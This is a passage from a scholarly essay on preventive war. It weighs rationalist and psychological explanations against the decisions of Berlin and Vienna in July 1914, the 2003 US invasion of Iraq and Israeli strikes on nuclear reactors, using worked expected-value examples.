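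The Nanjing experiment also left out the condition most likely to make players take risks to avoid losses. Its declining players started each round with none of the prize, whereas a declining state usually holds what its rival wants. They received 5 tokens at the start of every round to cover their losses, and average earnings were about $10. A direct test would keep the same payoffs and probabilities but give half of the declining players the 20 tokens at the start and have the rising player propose how many to take back. If those players fought more often, only the reference point could explain the difference. Dong and Huang (2026) have registered a further experiment in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, but its four versions vary economic integration and the availability of sanctions.

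### The strongest feasible test

For a real war, the best available evidence is the estimates that officials wrote down before the decision. These should cover the quantities that Levy's 1987 article says the preventive motive depends on: the expected rate of military decline, how far behind the state would fall, the probability of a later war and the chances of winning. Historians also need an estimate of what peace would bring, which governments record less often. Private staff papers are better evidence than speeches, since a minister arguing for war has reason to exaggerate both the danger of waiting and the prospects of victory.

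The reference point has to come from other documents, written before the crisis. A long-term budget, treaty or strategic plan can show what a government counted as its own before the debate over war began.

Suppose a state goes to war after its staff has estimated the chance of victory at 0.6 now and 0.25 later, and its diplomats have valued peace at 115. On those figures war is worth 110, so a risk-neutral leader would have kept the peace. If the leader wrote in his own notes that the current chance was 0.7, and he had no information that his staff lacked, overconfidence is the better explanation. If he accepted 0.6, and earlier budgets had counted on the full 200, the evidence favours loss aversion. If the estimates had instead been 0.1 for the later chance and 100 for peace, war would have been worth more than peace on average, and the historian would need no psychological explanation.

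A leader with a survival threshold of 150 would also fight given the figures 0.6 and 115, but he would reject an offer of 125, which the leader gambling to avoid a loss would accept. Historians therefore need to know which offers a government rejected in the last weeks before the war, and whether its estimates of the odds had changed by then.

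## The decisions in Berlin and Vienna in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a young Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and decided to attack it, and Germany promised its support even if Russia came to Serbia's defence. By 4 August five great powers were at war. Germany had the strongest army on the continent but worried about Russia's growth, while Austria-Hungary had been losing ground in the Balkans for years and worried about Serbia, a small neighbour backed by Russia. A theory that explains one government's decision may therefore not explain the other's.

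### What German leaders expected

On 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II met his senior commanders after hearing that Britain would not let Germany crush France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, called war unavoidable and wanted it "the sooner the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months so that the navy could finish widening the Kiel Canal. That delay would have ended in June 1914, and the historians Fritz Fischer and John Röhl read the meeting as something close to a decision for war. But the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, was not there, and the government then did little to prepare the economy for war. Admiral Georg von Müller, whose diary is the main source for the meeting, thought it had achieved almost nothing. For most of 1913 Germany also held Austria-Hungary back from attacking Serbia.

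Russia's "Great Programme", which became law in the summer of 1914, alarmed German officers most. It would add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917, while French loans paid for railways that would bring troops to Russia's western border sooner. The Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for a two-front war, relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready. The political scientist Dong Sun Lee traces how this plan shaped a declining Germany's motive for preventive war. The plan would fail once Russia could attack in strength before France fell, so gradual changes in Russian railways and recruitment meant a sudden change in Germany's prospects.

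In May 1914 Moltke's deputy, Georg von Waldersee, wrote that Germany still had a very good chance of winning quickly but would soon lose it. Moltke's Austro-Hungarian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, recalled in his memoirs that Moltke told him on 12 May that every delay made their chances worse. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote after the war that Moltke had asked him at about the same time to steer policy towards an early war, because Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Of these three accounts, only Waldersee's was written at the time, and when Jagow wrote his, civilians had reason to blame the generals.

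Jagow's letter of 18 July 1914 to Prince Karl Max Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, is better evidence. He wrote that Russia was not ready to fight but would overwhelm Germany with numbers in a few years. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not avoid a war if one came. Even here, though, Jagow was trying to win over an ambassador who thought the policy reckless.

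On 5 July the diplomat Alexander Hoyos brought a letter from Emperor Franz Joseph to Berlin. The Kaiser told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Vienna could count on Germany even if war with Russia followed, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg confirmed this the next day. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque". The ambassador reported that the Kaiser thought Russia was unprepared for war and would regret it if Vienna let so favourable a moment pass.

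### Did Bethmann want war or risk it?

The most quoted evidence on Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's thinking is the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler. The entry for 7 July describes Russia's growth as a nightmare weighing ever more heavily on Germany. On 8 July Riezler noted Bethmann's view that Germany could win if war came over a Balkan quarrel, because Austria-Hungary would then be sure to fight, and that if Russia backed down, Germany might break up the Franco-Russian alliance. A few days later Bethmann called the policy a "leap in the dark".

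Historians dispute the reliability of Riezler's diary, which Karl Dietrich Erdmann published in 1972. In 1983 Bernd Sösemann pointed out that the entries for July 1914 are on loose sheets, while later ones are in notebooks, and argued that Riezler had rewritten the July entries. Erdmann defended them. If Sösemann is right, they may show how Riezler later wanted the crisis to look. Bethmann privately told Conrad Haussmann, a liberal politician, later in the war that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war, because the generals had told him that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Haussmann recorded the remark. Bethmann had no obvious reason to invent an admission that damaged his government's case, though it did pass some of the responsibility to the army.

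If the diary is roughly reliable, Bethmann took a calculated risk. He hoped for a diplomatic victory and accepted that he might get a war. This is close to the trade-off between crisis and decline in Copeland's theory, but Copeland goes further and argues that Bethmann had come to prefer a major war to any negotiated peace, and that in the last week of July he worked to prevent a settlement and to make Russia look like the aggressor.

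The two readings differ over the night of 29–30 July. Lichnowsky had just reported that Britain was unlikely to stay out if Germany fought France. Within hours Bethmann was urging Vienna to accept mediation and halt its troops in Belgrade. Copeland treats this as a show for the record, while others see a real change of course. Levy argued in a 1990 article that German leaders most wanted a war confined to Serbia, would have accepted a continental war, and least wanted one that included Britain. A chancellor with those preferences would have backed down on hearing Lichnowsky's news. By the next evening, however, Bethmann had stopped pressing Vienna after reports of Russian mobilisation, and Moltke had separately urged Conrad to mobilise against Russia. Both camps rely on the same telegrams, and Bethmann left no private note explaining them.

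This disagreement is part of a longer one. In books published in 1961 and 1969, Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe and hoped a successful war would protect the conservative order at home. His chief opponent, Gerhard Ritter, saw a defensive government trapped by its own military plans. Copeland agrees with Fischer that Germany drove events, but he attributes this to fear of Russia instead of ambition or domestic politics. Fischer's best-known document, a list of war aims from September 1914, does not show whether he or Copeland is right, because it was written after the fighting began and a government afraid of Russia would also have wanted to push Russia back and cripple France.

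A conversation Bethmann had in early June 1914 counts against the domestic motive, at least for him. He told the Bavarian envoy, Count Hugo von Lerchenfeld, that a world war would strengthen the Social Democrats and bring down monarchies.

In another rationalist account, Germany was the rising power. Henripin (2007), in *Taking Strategic Interactions Seriously*, models a contest in which the leading state and its challenger are unsure how willing each will later be to fight over the international order. Applying the model to Britain and Germany from 1871 to 1914, he concludes that the war came from a German challenge to the order Britain led. The July records fit this poorly. German leaders wrote far more about Russia in 1917 than about overtaking Britain, and on 29 July Bethmann tried to secure British neutrality by promising to take no French territory in Europe. But those records cover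 only the weeks of decision, and a rivalry over order might have mattered more in forming the earlier alliances.

### The short war

The overconfidence explanation starts from German military planning. Van Evera (1984) describes a "cult of the offensive" in Europe before 1914. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a growing advantage, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win and that wars would be short. Bethmann expected a "brief storm". According to the political science site Good Authority, every continental power planned to open with an attack and would have done better on the defensive. Believing that attackers win also makes preventive war more attractive, since a state that expects to win by attacking loses more when its advantage passes.

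The German general staff planned for a short war but may not have expected one. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) argues that Germany had to win quickly because its economy was too weak to afford a long war, especially if Britain joined its enemies. Moltke had warned the Kaiser in 1905 that a war with France would be a long struggle between whole peoples, and in late July 1914 he wrote that the coming war would ruin European civilisation for decades. The historian Stig Förster concludes that the general staff did not believe in the short war it planned for. If he is right, the staff doubted the plan but considered it the least bad option, and Moltke looks more like Nagano in 1941 than like an overconfident general.

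Overconfidence explains Berlin's diplomacy better. Lichnowsky, Berlin's own expert, warned repeatedly that Britain would fight, and a similar warning had prompted the war council of 1912. Bethmann and Jagow nevertheless hoped until 29 July that Britain would stay neutral, so their error was more than bad luck.

### Vienna after the Balkan Wars

In the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, Serbia nearly doubled its territory and gained about one and a half million people. Austria-Hungary ruled millions of South Slavs whom Serbian nationalists hoped to bring into a larger state. It had kept Serbia from winning a port on the Adriatic, and in October 1913 it used an ultimatum to force Serbian troops out of Albania, but neither success reversed Serbia's growth. Romania, nominally Austria-Hungary's ally, was also moving away from the alliance.

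Conrad had long wanted to deal with this by war. He called for an attack on Serbia about twenty-five times in 1913 alone, but Franz Joseph, Franz Ferdinand and the foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, held him back. In 1914 he said that war would have been a game with the cards face up in 1908–09 and a game with some chances in 1912–13, but that it now meant staking everything. On the day of the assassination he wrote to Gina von Reininghaus, whom he later married, that the struggle would be hopeless but was still necessary, because so old a monarchy and so glorious an army could not go under without glory. She published the letter in the 1930s.

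Vienna passed up good odds and then fought at poor ones, as loss aversion predicts. However, Conrad had wanted war all along. The Emperor and Berchtold changed their minds, and the odds were not all that had changed for them. Serbia was larger, Germany now offered support it had earlier withheld, and Franz Ferdinand, the most powerful opponent of war in Vienna, had been murdered.

A memorandum on the Balkans helps to establish Vienna's reference point just before the crisis. Baron Franz von Matscheko, a foreign ministry official, completed it on 24 June. He treated the position since 1913 as intolerable, so the ministry had not accepted its losses. But he proposed diplomatic remedies, pressure on Romania and an alliance with Bulgaria, rather than war. The assassination of Franz Ferdinand may have turned a slow loss into an unbearable one, or it may have supplied the pretext and the German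 backing that war required.

The Hungarian prime minister, Count István Tisza, opposed an attack. At the joint council of ministers on 7 July, he disputed the military forecast, arguing that France's low birth rate would in time leave Germany with more troops to spare for Russia. Berchtold answered that Russia's population growth outweighed this, and the war minister said it was better to fight now. The ministers knew the same facts but weighed the trend differently. Tisza gave way on 14 July, on condition that the monarchy annexed no significant Serbian territory, because he did not want more Slav subjects, who would weaken Hungary's position within the monarchy. Historians have suggested that he gave way because he feared losing Germany's support or leaving Romania free to claim Transylvania, and either fear could have persuaded him without changing his view of the odds.

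The odds depended above all on Russia. Suppose, in the province example, that the declining state has a 0.9 chance of beating a small neighbour alone but only 0.3 if the neighbour's protector joins in. If *r* is the probability that the protector fights, the value of war is

200 × (0.9 − 0.6*r*) − 10 = 170 − 120*r*.

If peace is worth 115, a risk-neutral leader attacks when *r* is below about 0.46, and a leader who measures losses from 200 attacks when it is below about 0.52. The attitude to loss moves the threshold by only six percentage points, and Vienna could easily have misjudged Russia by more than that. Russia had given way in 1909 and had not fought over Serbia's port in 1912–13, so Vienna had some reason to expect it to back down again. Even so, Conrad, who called the war a desperate gamble, seems to have been thinking wishfully when he sent a large reserve force south against Serbia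 as though Russia would stay out. He then had to turn it round.

### Everyone's favourite year

If two rivals agree about the military trend, a good year for one to fight should be a bad year for the other, so Germany's fear of 1917 implies that Russia should have been content to wait. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all the continental great powers nevertheless saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war, and concludes that the case shows the limits of rationalist explanations and of the bargaining theory of war. According to *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, a notice from SIWPS, his research institute at Columbia University, he attributes the paradox to anxieties about allies and to domestic politics.

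Germany and France could each expect their own coalition to be at its best in the summer of 1914, even though the two coalitions were opposed. Bethmann thought a Balkan quarrel would guarantee that Austria-Hungary fought beside Germany, and for France the same quarrel guaranteed that Russia would fight. French parties hostile to the new three-year term of military service had also done well in the elections of spring 1914, so France's army might soon shrink.

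Snyder and Levy (2015), in *Correspondence*, debated whether the powers paradoxically all saw 1914 as a favourable time for war. Levy doubted that they did, and the Russian case supports him better than Snyder. Russia's rearmament programme was three years from completion. According to the later memoirs of the finance minister, Peter Bark, the war minister conceded at a meeting of ministers on 24 July that rearmament was incomplete but saw no reason to retreat. A government can think a year bad for war and still prefer war to backing down. If Russia did so, its conduct needs an explanation other than preventive logic, and there is no paradox in Germany's conduct.

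A 2017 article by Levy and the historian William Mulligan examines how Russia responded as the target of a preventive motive. Russia could have avoided a quarrel until it was stronger, but it stood firm for Serbia. Its leaders believed that giving way in earlier crises had encouraged more demands, so they expected to lose influence in the Balkans, and perhaps their allies' trust, if they made concessions. Commitment models usually treat the chance that a rival will go to war now as known, but in 1914 each government had to guess how the other would interpret restraint. Levy and Mulligan's later article, *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, compares July 1914 with the crises before it. The power shift was already visible in the winter of 1912–13, when Austria-Hungary and Russia partly mobilised and then stood down, so a theory that relies on the trend alone has to explain why war came in 1914 but not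 then.

### Odds, timing and concessions

The table scores the theories on the three kinds of evidence that the records allow.

| Evidence | Copeland's theory | Commitment models | Loss aversion | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin: recorded odds | Good fit | Good fit | Poor fit | Good fit on Britain, doubtful on the army |
| Berlin: timing | Partial fit | Good fit | Poor fit | Partial fit |
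| Berlin: concessions | Disputed | Untested | Untested | Partial fit |
| Vienna: recorded odds | Poor fit | Partial fit | Good fit for Conrad | Good fit on Russia |
| Vienna: timing | Poor fit | Partial fit | Good fit | Partial fit |
| Vienna: concessions | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit | Partial fit |

In the Berlin records, the odds of victory are good in 1914 and worse later, as both rationalist theories predict, which leaves loss aversion little to explain. Copeland's theory still has to explain why Germany did not attack in 1905. In the same June 1914 conversation with Lerchenfeld, Bethmann agreed that 1905 had been the best moment for a preventive war, and said the Kaiser had never wanted one. Russia's Great Programme came only in 1913, so the theory depends on when German leaders recognised their decline. Commitment models fit a war at any time before 1917, so the Sarajevo murder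 is needed to explain why it came in 1914 and not in 1915.

The proposals of late July concerned Serbia, but Germany's complaint was about Russian recruits and railways. No government offered to slow Russia's Great Programme, and Russia could hardly have agreed to do so during the crisis, so Germany's response to such a concession was never tested. The Kaiser's reactions show only that he was less committed to war than his generals. On 28 July, after reading Serbia's reply to the Austro-Hungarian ultimatum, he wrote that every reason for war had gone, and suggested occupying Belgrade as a guarantee. Bethmann passed the idea on late and in a weakened form.

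Austria-Hungary's ministers decided on 7 July, over Tisza's objections, to make demands that Serbia would have to refuse. Serbia accepted most of them on 25 July but would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a judicial inquiry on its soil. Vienna broke off relations the same day and declared war on 28 July. On 31 July Berchtold told the ministers that a halt in Belgrade would be worthless because the Serbian army would survive intact and attack in two or three years, when conditions would be much worse for the monarchy. This argument, recorded in the official minutes, is almost the commitment problem as Fearon describes it. Serbia could not bind itself to keep its promises, and even occupying its capital would not give Austria-Hungary enough security. But Berchtold was defending a war he had already begun, so he may have arrived at this reasoning after making the choice. A loss-averse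 leader who could not accept another partial success like that of 1913 could have made the same argument.

Some gaps in the record are permanent, because an air raid in 1945 destroyed most of the Prussian army's archive and much of Bethmann's private correspondence is also lost. Testimony cannot fill them. Kronenbitter's *Austria-Hungary's Decision for War* begins with Berchtold trying five years later to reconstruct the Hoyos mission, the talks with Russia and the British proposals of late July, and failing to recall them accurately. No general in either capital wrote down a probability of victory. "Still very favourable" could mean 0.55 or 0.8, and in the province example a risk-neutral leader facing the mild decline would keep the peace at 0.55 and fight at 0.8.

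## The US invasion of Iraq in 2003

The United States was not in decline by any of Copeland's measures when it invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. Iraq had an ill-equipped army, and its economy had shrunk under twelve years of sanctions. American leaders said they feared that Iraq would build a nuclear weapon, which Levy notes might have threatened America's allies sooner than the United States itself. The nuclear programme over which the Bush administration went to war did not exist, whereas German officers in 1914 could count Russian recruits and railway lines.

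### Estimates before the war and findings after it

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It judged that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably make one within the decade if nobody stopped it, and might make one within a few months to a year if it got fissile material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear programme. Experts there and at the Department of Energy thought that a shipment of aluminium tubes was for rockets, not for uranium centrifuges as the administration said.

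The CIA also judged that Saddam Hussein was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, but would become much less restrained if he thought he could no longer deter an invasion. If this was right, a war to keep his weapons away from terrorists could make him more likely to use them.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. It reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The group also concluded that he wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

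The administration's forecasts of the war's cost were just as wrong. In late 2002 the White House budget director expected it to cost $50–60 billion. The president's economic adviser Lawrence Lindsey had suggested $100–200 billion and lost his job within months. By 2014 the United States had spent about $815 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nearly 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqis had died.

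### War on suspicion

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) apply their model of hidden arming to this case. A nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam from any outside attempt to remove him, and Washington expected to lose little in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made the administration less confident that its intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time. They also made it expect more harm from an Iraqi bomb, which Iraq might give to terrorists.

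The second change could sharply lower the threshold for attack. In the earlier example of secret arming, war cost the stronger state 10 and an undetected weapon cost it 60, so it attacked if it thought the chance of secret arming was above one in six. If an undetected weapon would cost 200, the threshold falls to one in twenty. Debs and Monteiro cite the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. A risk-neutral leader would attack at a 1 percent chance only if the weapon would cost at least 1,000, a hundred times as much as the war.

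Debs and Monteiro concede that a rationalist theory cannot explain why the administration expected so much harm from an Iraqi bomb. The concession is large because this estimate determines whether the war made sense.

A Washington Monthly commentary objects that the theory does not explain the occupation, which was part of the plan from the start. A defender of the theory could answer that destroying facilities would not have removed Saddam's wish to rebuild them, and the Iraq Survey Group's report gives this some support. But that answer means the calculation must include the cost of occupying Iraq.

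### Lake's objection

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, accepts that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed, but he thinks bargaining theory misses the main errors. In his view, leaders in Washington and Baghdad held "self-deluding beliefs", and the Bush administration ignored the cost of governing Iraq after the war. He adds that commitment and information problems exist everywhere, so they cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq in particular. Debs and Monteiro reply that these problems vary in severity. They also argue that misperceptions did not cause the war, since a rational leader could have chosen it without them.

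Lake has the stronger argument on costs. The war cost about sixteen times the $50 billion that the administration expected. If the cost of war in the example rises in proportion, from 10 to 163, a leader who expects a weapon to cost 200 should attack only if the chance of secret arming is above 80 percent. If the leader expects the weapon to cost 1,000, the threshold is still 16 percent. A more accurate forecast would therefore have ruled out the war even for someone following the one percent doctrine. Underestimating the cost may have been necessary for the war, unless the president thought secret arming very likely.

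Lake argues that everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons, so the uncertainty the model requires was absent. Debs and Monteiro answer that officials were not certain Saddam was arming but could not rule it out. A report from September 2002 supports them. In it, the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate said that its knowledge of different parts of Iraq's weapons programmes ranged from nothing to about 75 percent, and that evidence on the nuclear programme was especially thin. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld passed the report to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff with a note calling it "big", so he knew how little the agencies knew, whatever he said in public.

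Lake also asks why Saddam did not prove that he had disarmed. He answers that Saddam wanted Iran and his domestic opponents to think he might still have the weapons, and the Iraq Survey Group partly agreed. Later research with captured Iraqi records casts doubt on this. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings, finds no new evidence of a bluff aimed at Iran. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons, along with records that could have proved it had done so, and for years it admitted only what it thought inspectors already knew. Iraqi leaders feared that each new admission would bring more punishment.

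In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over boxes of hidden documents. The disclosure convinced Western governments that Iraq was a skilled deceiver, though the CIA concluded in 2004 that it had been a real attempt to come clean. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that sanctions should stay even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In 1998 Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had "nothing; not even one screw".

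A second commitment problem was thus that the United States could not credibly promise to stop punishing Iraq. This gave Saddam little reason to be open, and his secrecy fed American suspicion. He therefore looks less irrational than Lake suggests, although he still judged in 1998 that a full-scale war was unlikely.

### A small risk that became intolerable

Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the war stops at the administration's low tolerance for risk, which a psychological explanation would try to account for. In February 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell said that sanctions had kept Saddam from developing any significant capability with weapons of mass destruction. Within about a year the president was talking of removing him. Iraq had changed little in between, but American leaders may have changed the reference point from which they measured losses. They had accepted a contained Iraq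 as normal before the September 11 attacks, but if they then took complete safety as their reference point, they would have seen any remaining danger as a loss.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of secret arming, which would cause a loss of 1,000. The United States was almost sure to defeat Iraq's army, so war can count as a certain loss. A risk-neutral leader would accept a loss of up to 10 to remove the danger. With Tversky and Kahneman's numbers, a leader who measures from complete safety would accept up to about 26, because he treats a 1 percent chance as if it were about 4 percent. A leader who is used to the danger counts its removal as a gain and war as a loss. Because he gives losses more weight than gains, he would accept only about 10. The change of reference point thus makes a leader willing to accept a loss about two and a half times as large.

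This mechanism differs from the one in the province example, where the leader gambles to avoid a certain loss. In Iraq, war looked like the safe choice and continued containment like the gamble. If prospect theory explains the invasion, it does so the way it explains buying insurance, through the extra weight people give to small probabilities. Without that extra weight, the leader, being risk-seeking in losses, would accept a certain loss of only about 5 to avoid the gamble.

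There is little evidence for the psychological explanation. The one percent doctrine is more extreme than anything in Tversky and Kahneman's data, and closer to what Kahneman and Renshon call pseudo-certainty. The attacks also gave leaders a rational reason to worry more, since the intelligence agencies had failed to stop them. The psychological explanation would gain support if a leader hardly relaxed as the evidence became more reassuring. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. If such news cut the perceived chance of a secret weapon from 5 percent to 1 percent, a risk-neutral leader would fear one a fifth as much. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the fear would fall only to about a third, and the leader would go considerably further to be completely certain.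 Debs and Monteiro themselves say that Washington demanded incontrovertible evidence of disarmament.

### The occupation

American forces defeated Iraq's army within weeks, but the administration's confidence was mostly about what would follow the fighting. Cheney predicted days before the invasion that Iraqis would greet the troops as liberators, and a military plan from August 2002 assumed that only 5,000 American troops would remain by the end of 2006. The actual number was well over 100,000.

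Leaders had reason to doubt these expectations. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, warned that rival groups might fight one another after Saddam fell. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told the Senate in February that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called that figure "wildly off the mark". He had no better information than the experts he contradicted, which suggests overconfidence.

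Lake suspects that the administration avoided making a realistic forecast because one would have reduced public support for the war. But private planning for a quick withdrawal suggests that the optimism was at least partly sincere. The forecasts date from after the president had begun to favour war, however, which fits Johnson and Tierney's argument that confidence rises after a decision. Overconfidence may therefore have removed a reason to call off the war without having been the original motive for it.

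### Was it a preventive war?

Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, doubts that fear of Iraqi weapons caused the war at all. He notes that Debs and Monteiro support their claim about American motives with three public statements and a memoir, although the administration was campaigning to win support for the war. Officials also overstated other threats. *Why the Bush Administration Invaded Iraq* (2008) argues that they asserted a link between Iraq and the September 11 attacks to mobilise the public and Congress. In January 2002, a Pentagon official told a colleague that his staff had found "few direct links" between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

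Butt also cites the administration's behaviour. A government that attacked because it was unsure what Iraq was doing should have wanted more information. The administration never asked for an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, and the agencies wrote one only because members of Congress demanded it. Inspectors made more than 700 visits to over 500 sites between November 2002 and March 2003 with little help from American intelligence. Iraq offered through intermediaries to let thousands of American troops or FBI agents search the country, but Washington turned the offers down.

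Memoirs and records suggest that Bush decided early to remove Saddam. In July 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told the diplomat Richard Haass that the president had already made up his mind. The same month, the head of British intelligence reported that in Washington "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". In March 2003 Bush said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. But in early January 2003 he had told Rice that the United States would "probably" have to go to war, which suggests that he had not quite decided. The historian Melvyn Leffler, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, concludes that the administration threatened Iraq without ever deciding whether it wanted disarmament or a new regime.

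Butt himself argues that the United States fought to show its strength, because the September 11 attacks had damaged its standing, Afghanistan was too weak an opponent to restore it, and no concession from Saddam could have had the same effect as a victory. On the evening of the attacks, Rumsfeld said that the United States needed to bomb something else to prove it was "big and strong". Such a war would still be preventive under Renshon's broad definition, which includes a loss of status, but not under Levy's, since the war's aim was not to stop a shift in military power.

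The evidence that the invasion was meant to demonstrate strength comes mainly from Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz and their aide Douglas Feith in the weeks after the 11 September attacks, when Bush chose to fight in Afghanistan first. Rumsfeld's memorandum of 30 September 2001 proposed new regimes in Afghanistan and "another key State (or two)" to make governments stop supporting terrorists. Imposing them would demonstrate strength, but the purpose would be to prevent later attacks. Butt accepts that the preventive explanation is difficult to rule out.

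### Why 2003, and why Iraq

The most important comparisons are with 1998 and with North Korea. In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors. In October Congress made removing Saddam's regime official policy, and in December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days and then stopped. In 2003 North Korea was much closer to a bomb than Iraq was. It had expelled inspectors in December 2002, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006.

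| Explanation | Why 2003 and not 1998 | Why Iraq and not North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about arming | The attacks reduced trust in intelligence and raised the feared harm | A war in Korea would cost far more |
| Intolerance of small risks | The attacks made complete safety the reference point | No answer without the cost of war |
| Overconfidence | Partial: quick success in Afghanistan may have raised confidence | Iraq looked easy after the 1991 war |
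| Demonstration of strength | The attacks damaged American standing | Saddam had defied the United States since 1991, and Iraq looked beatable |

Uncertainty about Iraq's weapons does not by itself explain when the United States attacked. The United States knew least about those weapons between the inspectors' departure in December 1998 and their return in November 2002, and it attacked when it was learning more every week. Debs and Monteiro's explanation therefore depends on how the September 11 attacks changed the administration's fears, and the psychological account describes that change better than theirs does. Practical pressures help explain why the invasion began in March 2003. The Pentagon warned that the troops massed near Iraq could not stay ready through the summer heat, and Rice argued that a president who had threatened force had to follow through.

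The rationalist explanation is stronger for North Korea. North Korean artillery could have inflicted heavy losses on South Korea, an American ally, as soon as a war began. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few options there. This second argument is less convincing, since North Korea could also have sold a weapon to terrorists. Leaders who could tolerate no risk would have had more to fear from North Korea than from Iraq, so the expected losses from war must have limited even the one percent doctrine.

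George Tenet, the director of the CIA during the invasion, wrote in his 2007 memoir that he knew of no serious debate within the administration about whether the Iraqi threat was imminent. Minutes from 1941 show Japan's leaders comparing war with a settlement, but no similar American record comparing the invasion with continued inspections has appeared. Historians therefore have to infer how bad the president thought it would be to leave Saddam in power.

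## Strikes on nuclear programmes from Osirak to Iran

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to rule out an Iraqi nuclear weapon, while other governments have bombed the sites where a rival might build one. These strikes are the closest historical parallel to the question Burdette and Demelash ask about AI, because the rival's power grows in one step, when it completes the weapon. Until then the programme depends on buildings that aircraft can hit, and a state that fears the weapon has to choose between bombing them and accepting the weapon.

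A strike on a nuclear programme usually risks far less than a war between great powers. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. A government's willingness to bomb a weaker state's reactor is therefore weak evidence that it would attack a state of equal strength.

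### What a strike has to be worth

In the earlier example of secret arming, where a rival's weapon would cost the stronger state 60 and a war 10, the threshold for attack was one in six. Suppose the stronger state can bomb a single facility instead, at a cost of 3. It should strike if

*q* × *e* × 60 > 3,

where *q* is the chance that the rival will otherwise get the weapon next period and *e* is the chance that the strike prevents this. If the strike is sure to work, the threshold for *q* is one in twenty. If it works half the time, the threshold is one in ten.

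A state may strike because its cost of attacking falls from 10 to 3, even if its rival's programme has not advanced. It also has reason to attack earlier if the programme has one vulnerable site than if it is spread over many.

Under prospect theory, a leader who measures losses from today's safety is quicker than a risk-neutral leader to strike a programme that is far from success, and slower to strike one that is close to it. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, he would accept a certain loss of about 5 to remove a 5 percent chance of losing 60, where a risk-neutral leader would accept 3. To remove an even chance of the same loss, he would accept only about 24, where the risk-neutral leader would accept 30. The two would accept the same certain loss when the chance is about one in four.

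### The reactors in Iraq and Syria

France built Osirak for Iraq as a civilian research reactor, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that nuclear material is used only for peaceful purposes. In 1977 Israel proposed a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear sites to Iran, but Iran was not interested. Iranian aircraft bombed Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but caused only minor damage.

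Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) reports that Israeli leaders had watched Iraq's progress for two years and debated the raid at length. The heads of the Mossad and of military intelligence opposed it. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam would have built several bombs and "another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people".

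Begin feared a distant threat, since Iraq was not close to having a bomb. But the reactor was close to starting up, and the Israeli government argued that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Begin also faced an election on 30 June and doubted that the opposition would act if it won. He therefore had two reasons to think that Israel would not be able or willing to strike later, and neither depends on his attitude to losses.

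In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could easily destroy the target, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September, before it began operating. The Israeli government kept silent, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid the humiliation of admitting the attack. Syria did not retaliate, and few leaders condemned the raid.

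Bas and Coe's model, in which a state attacks only when a breakthrough seems imminent, does not fit these two raids if the breakthrough is getting the bomb, but it fits better if the breakthrough is starting the reactor, after which a strike would have much worse consequences.

### Whether the Osirak raid slowed Iraq

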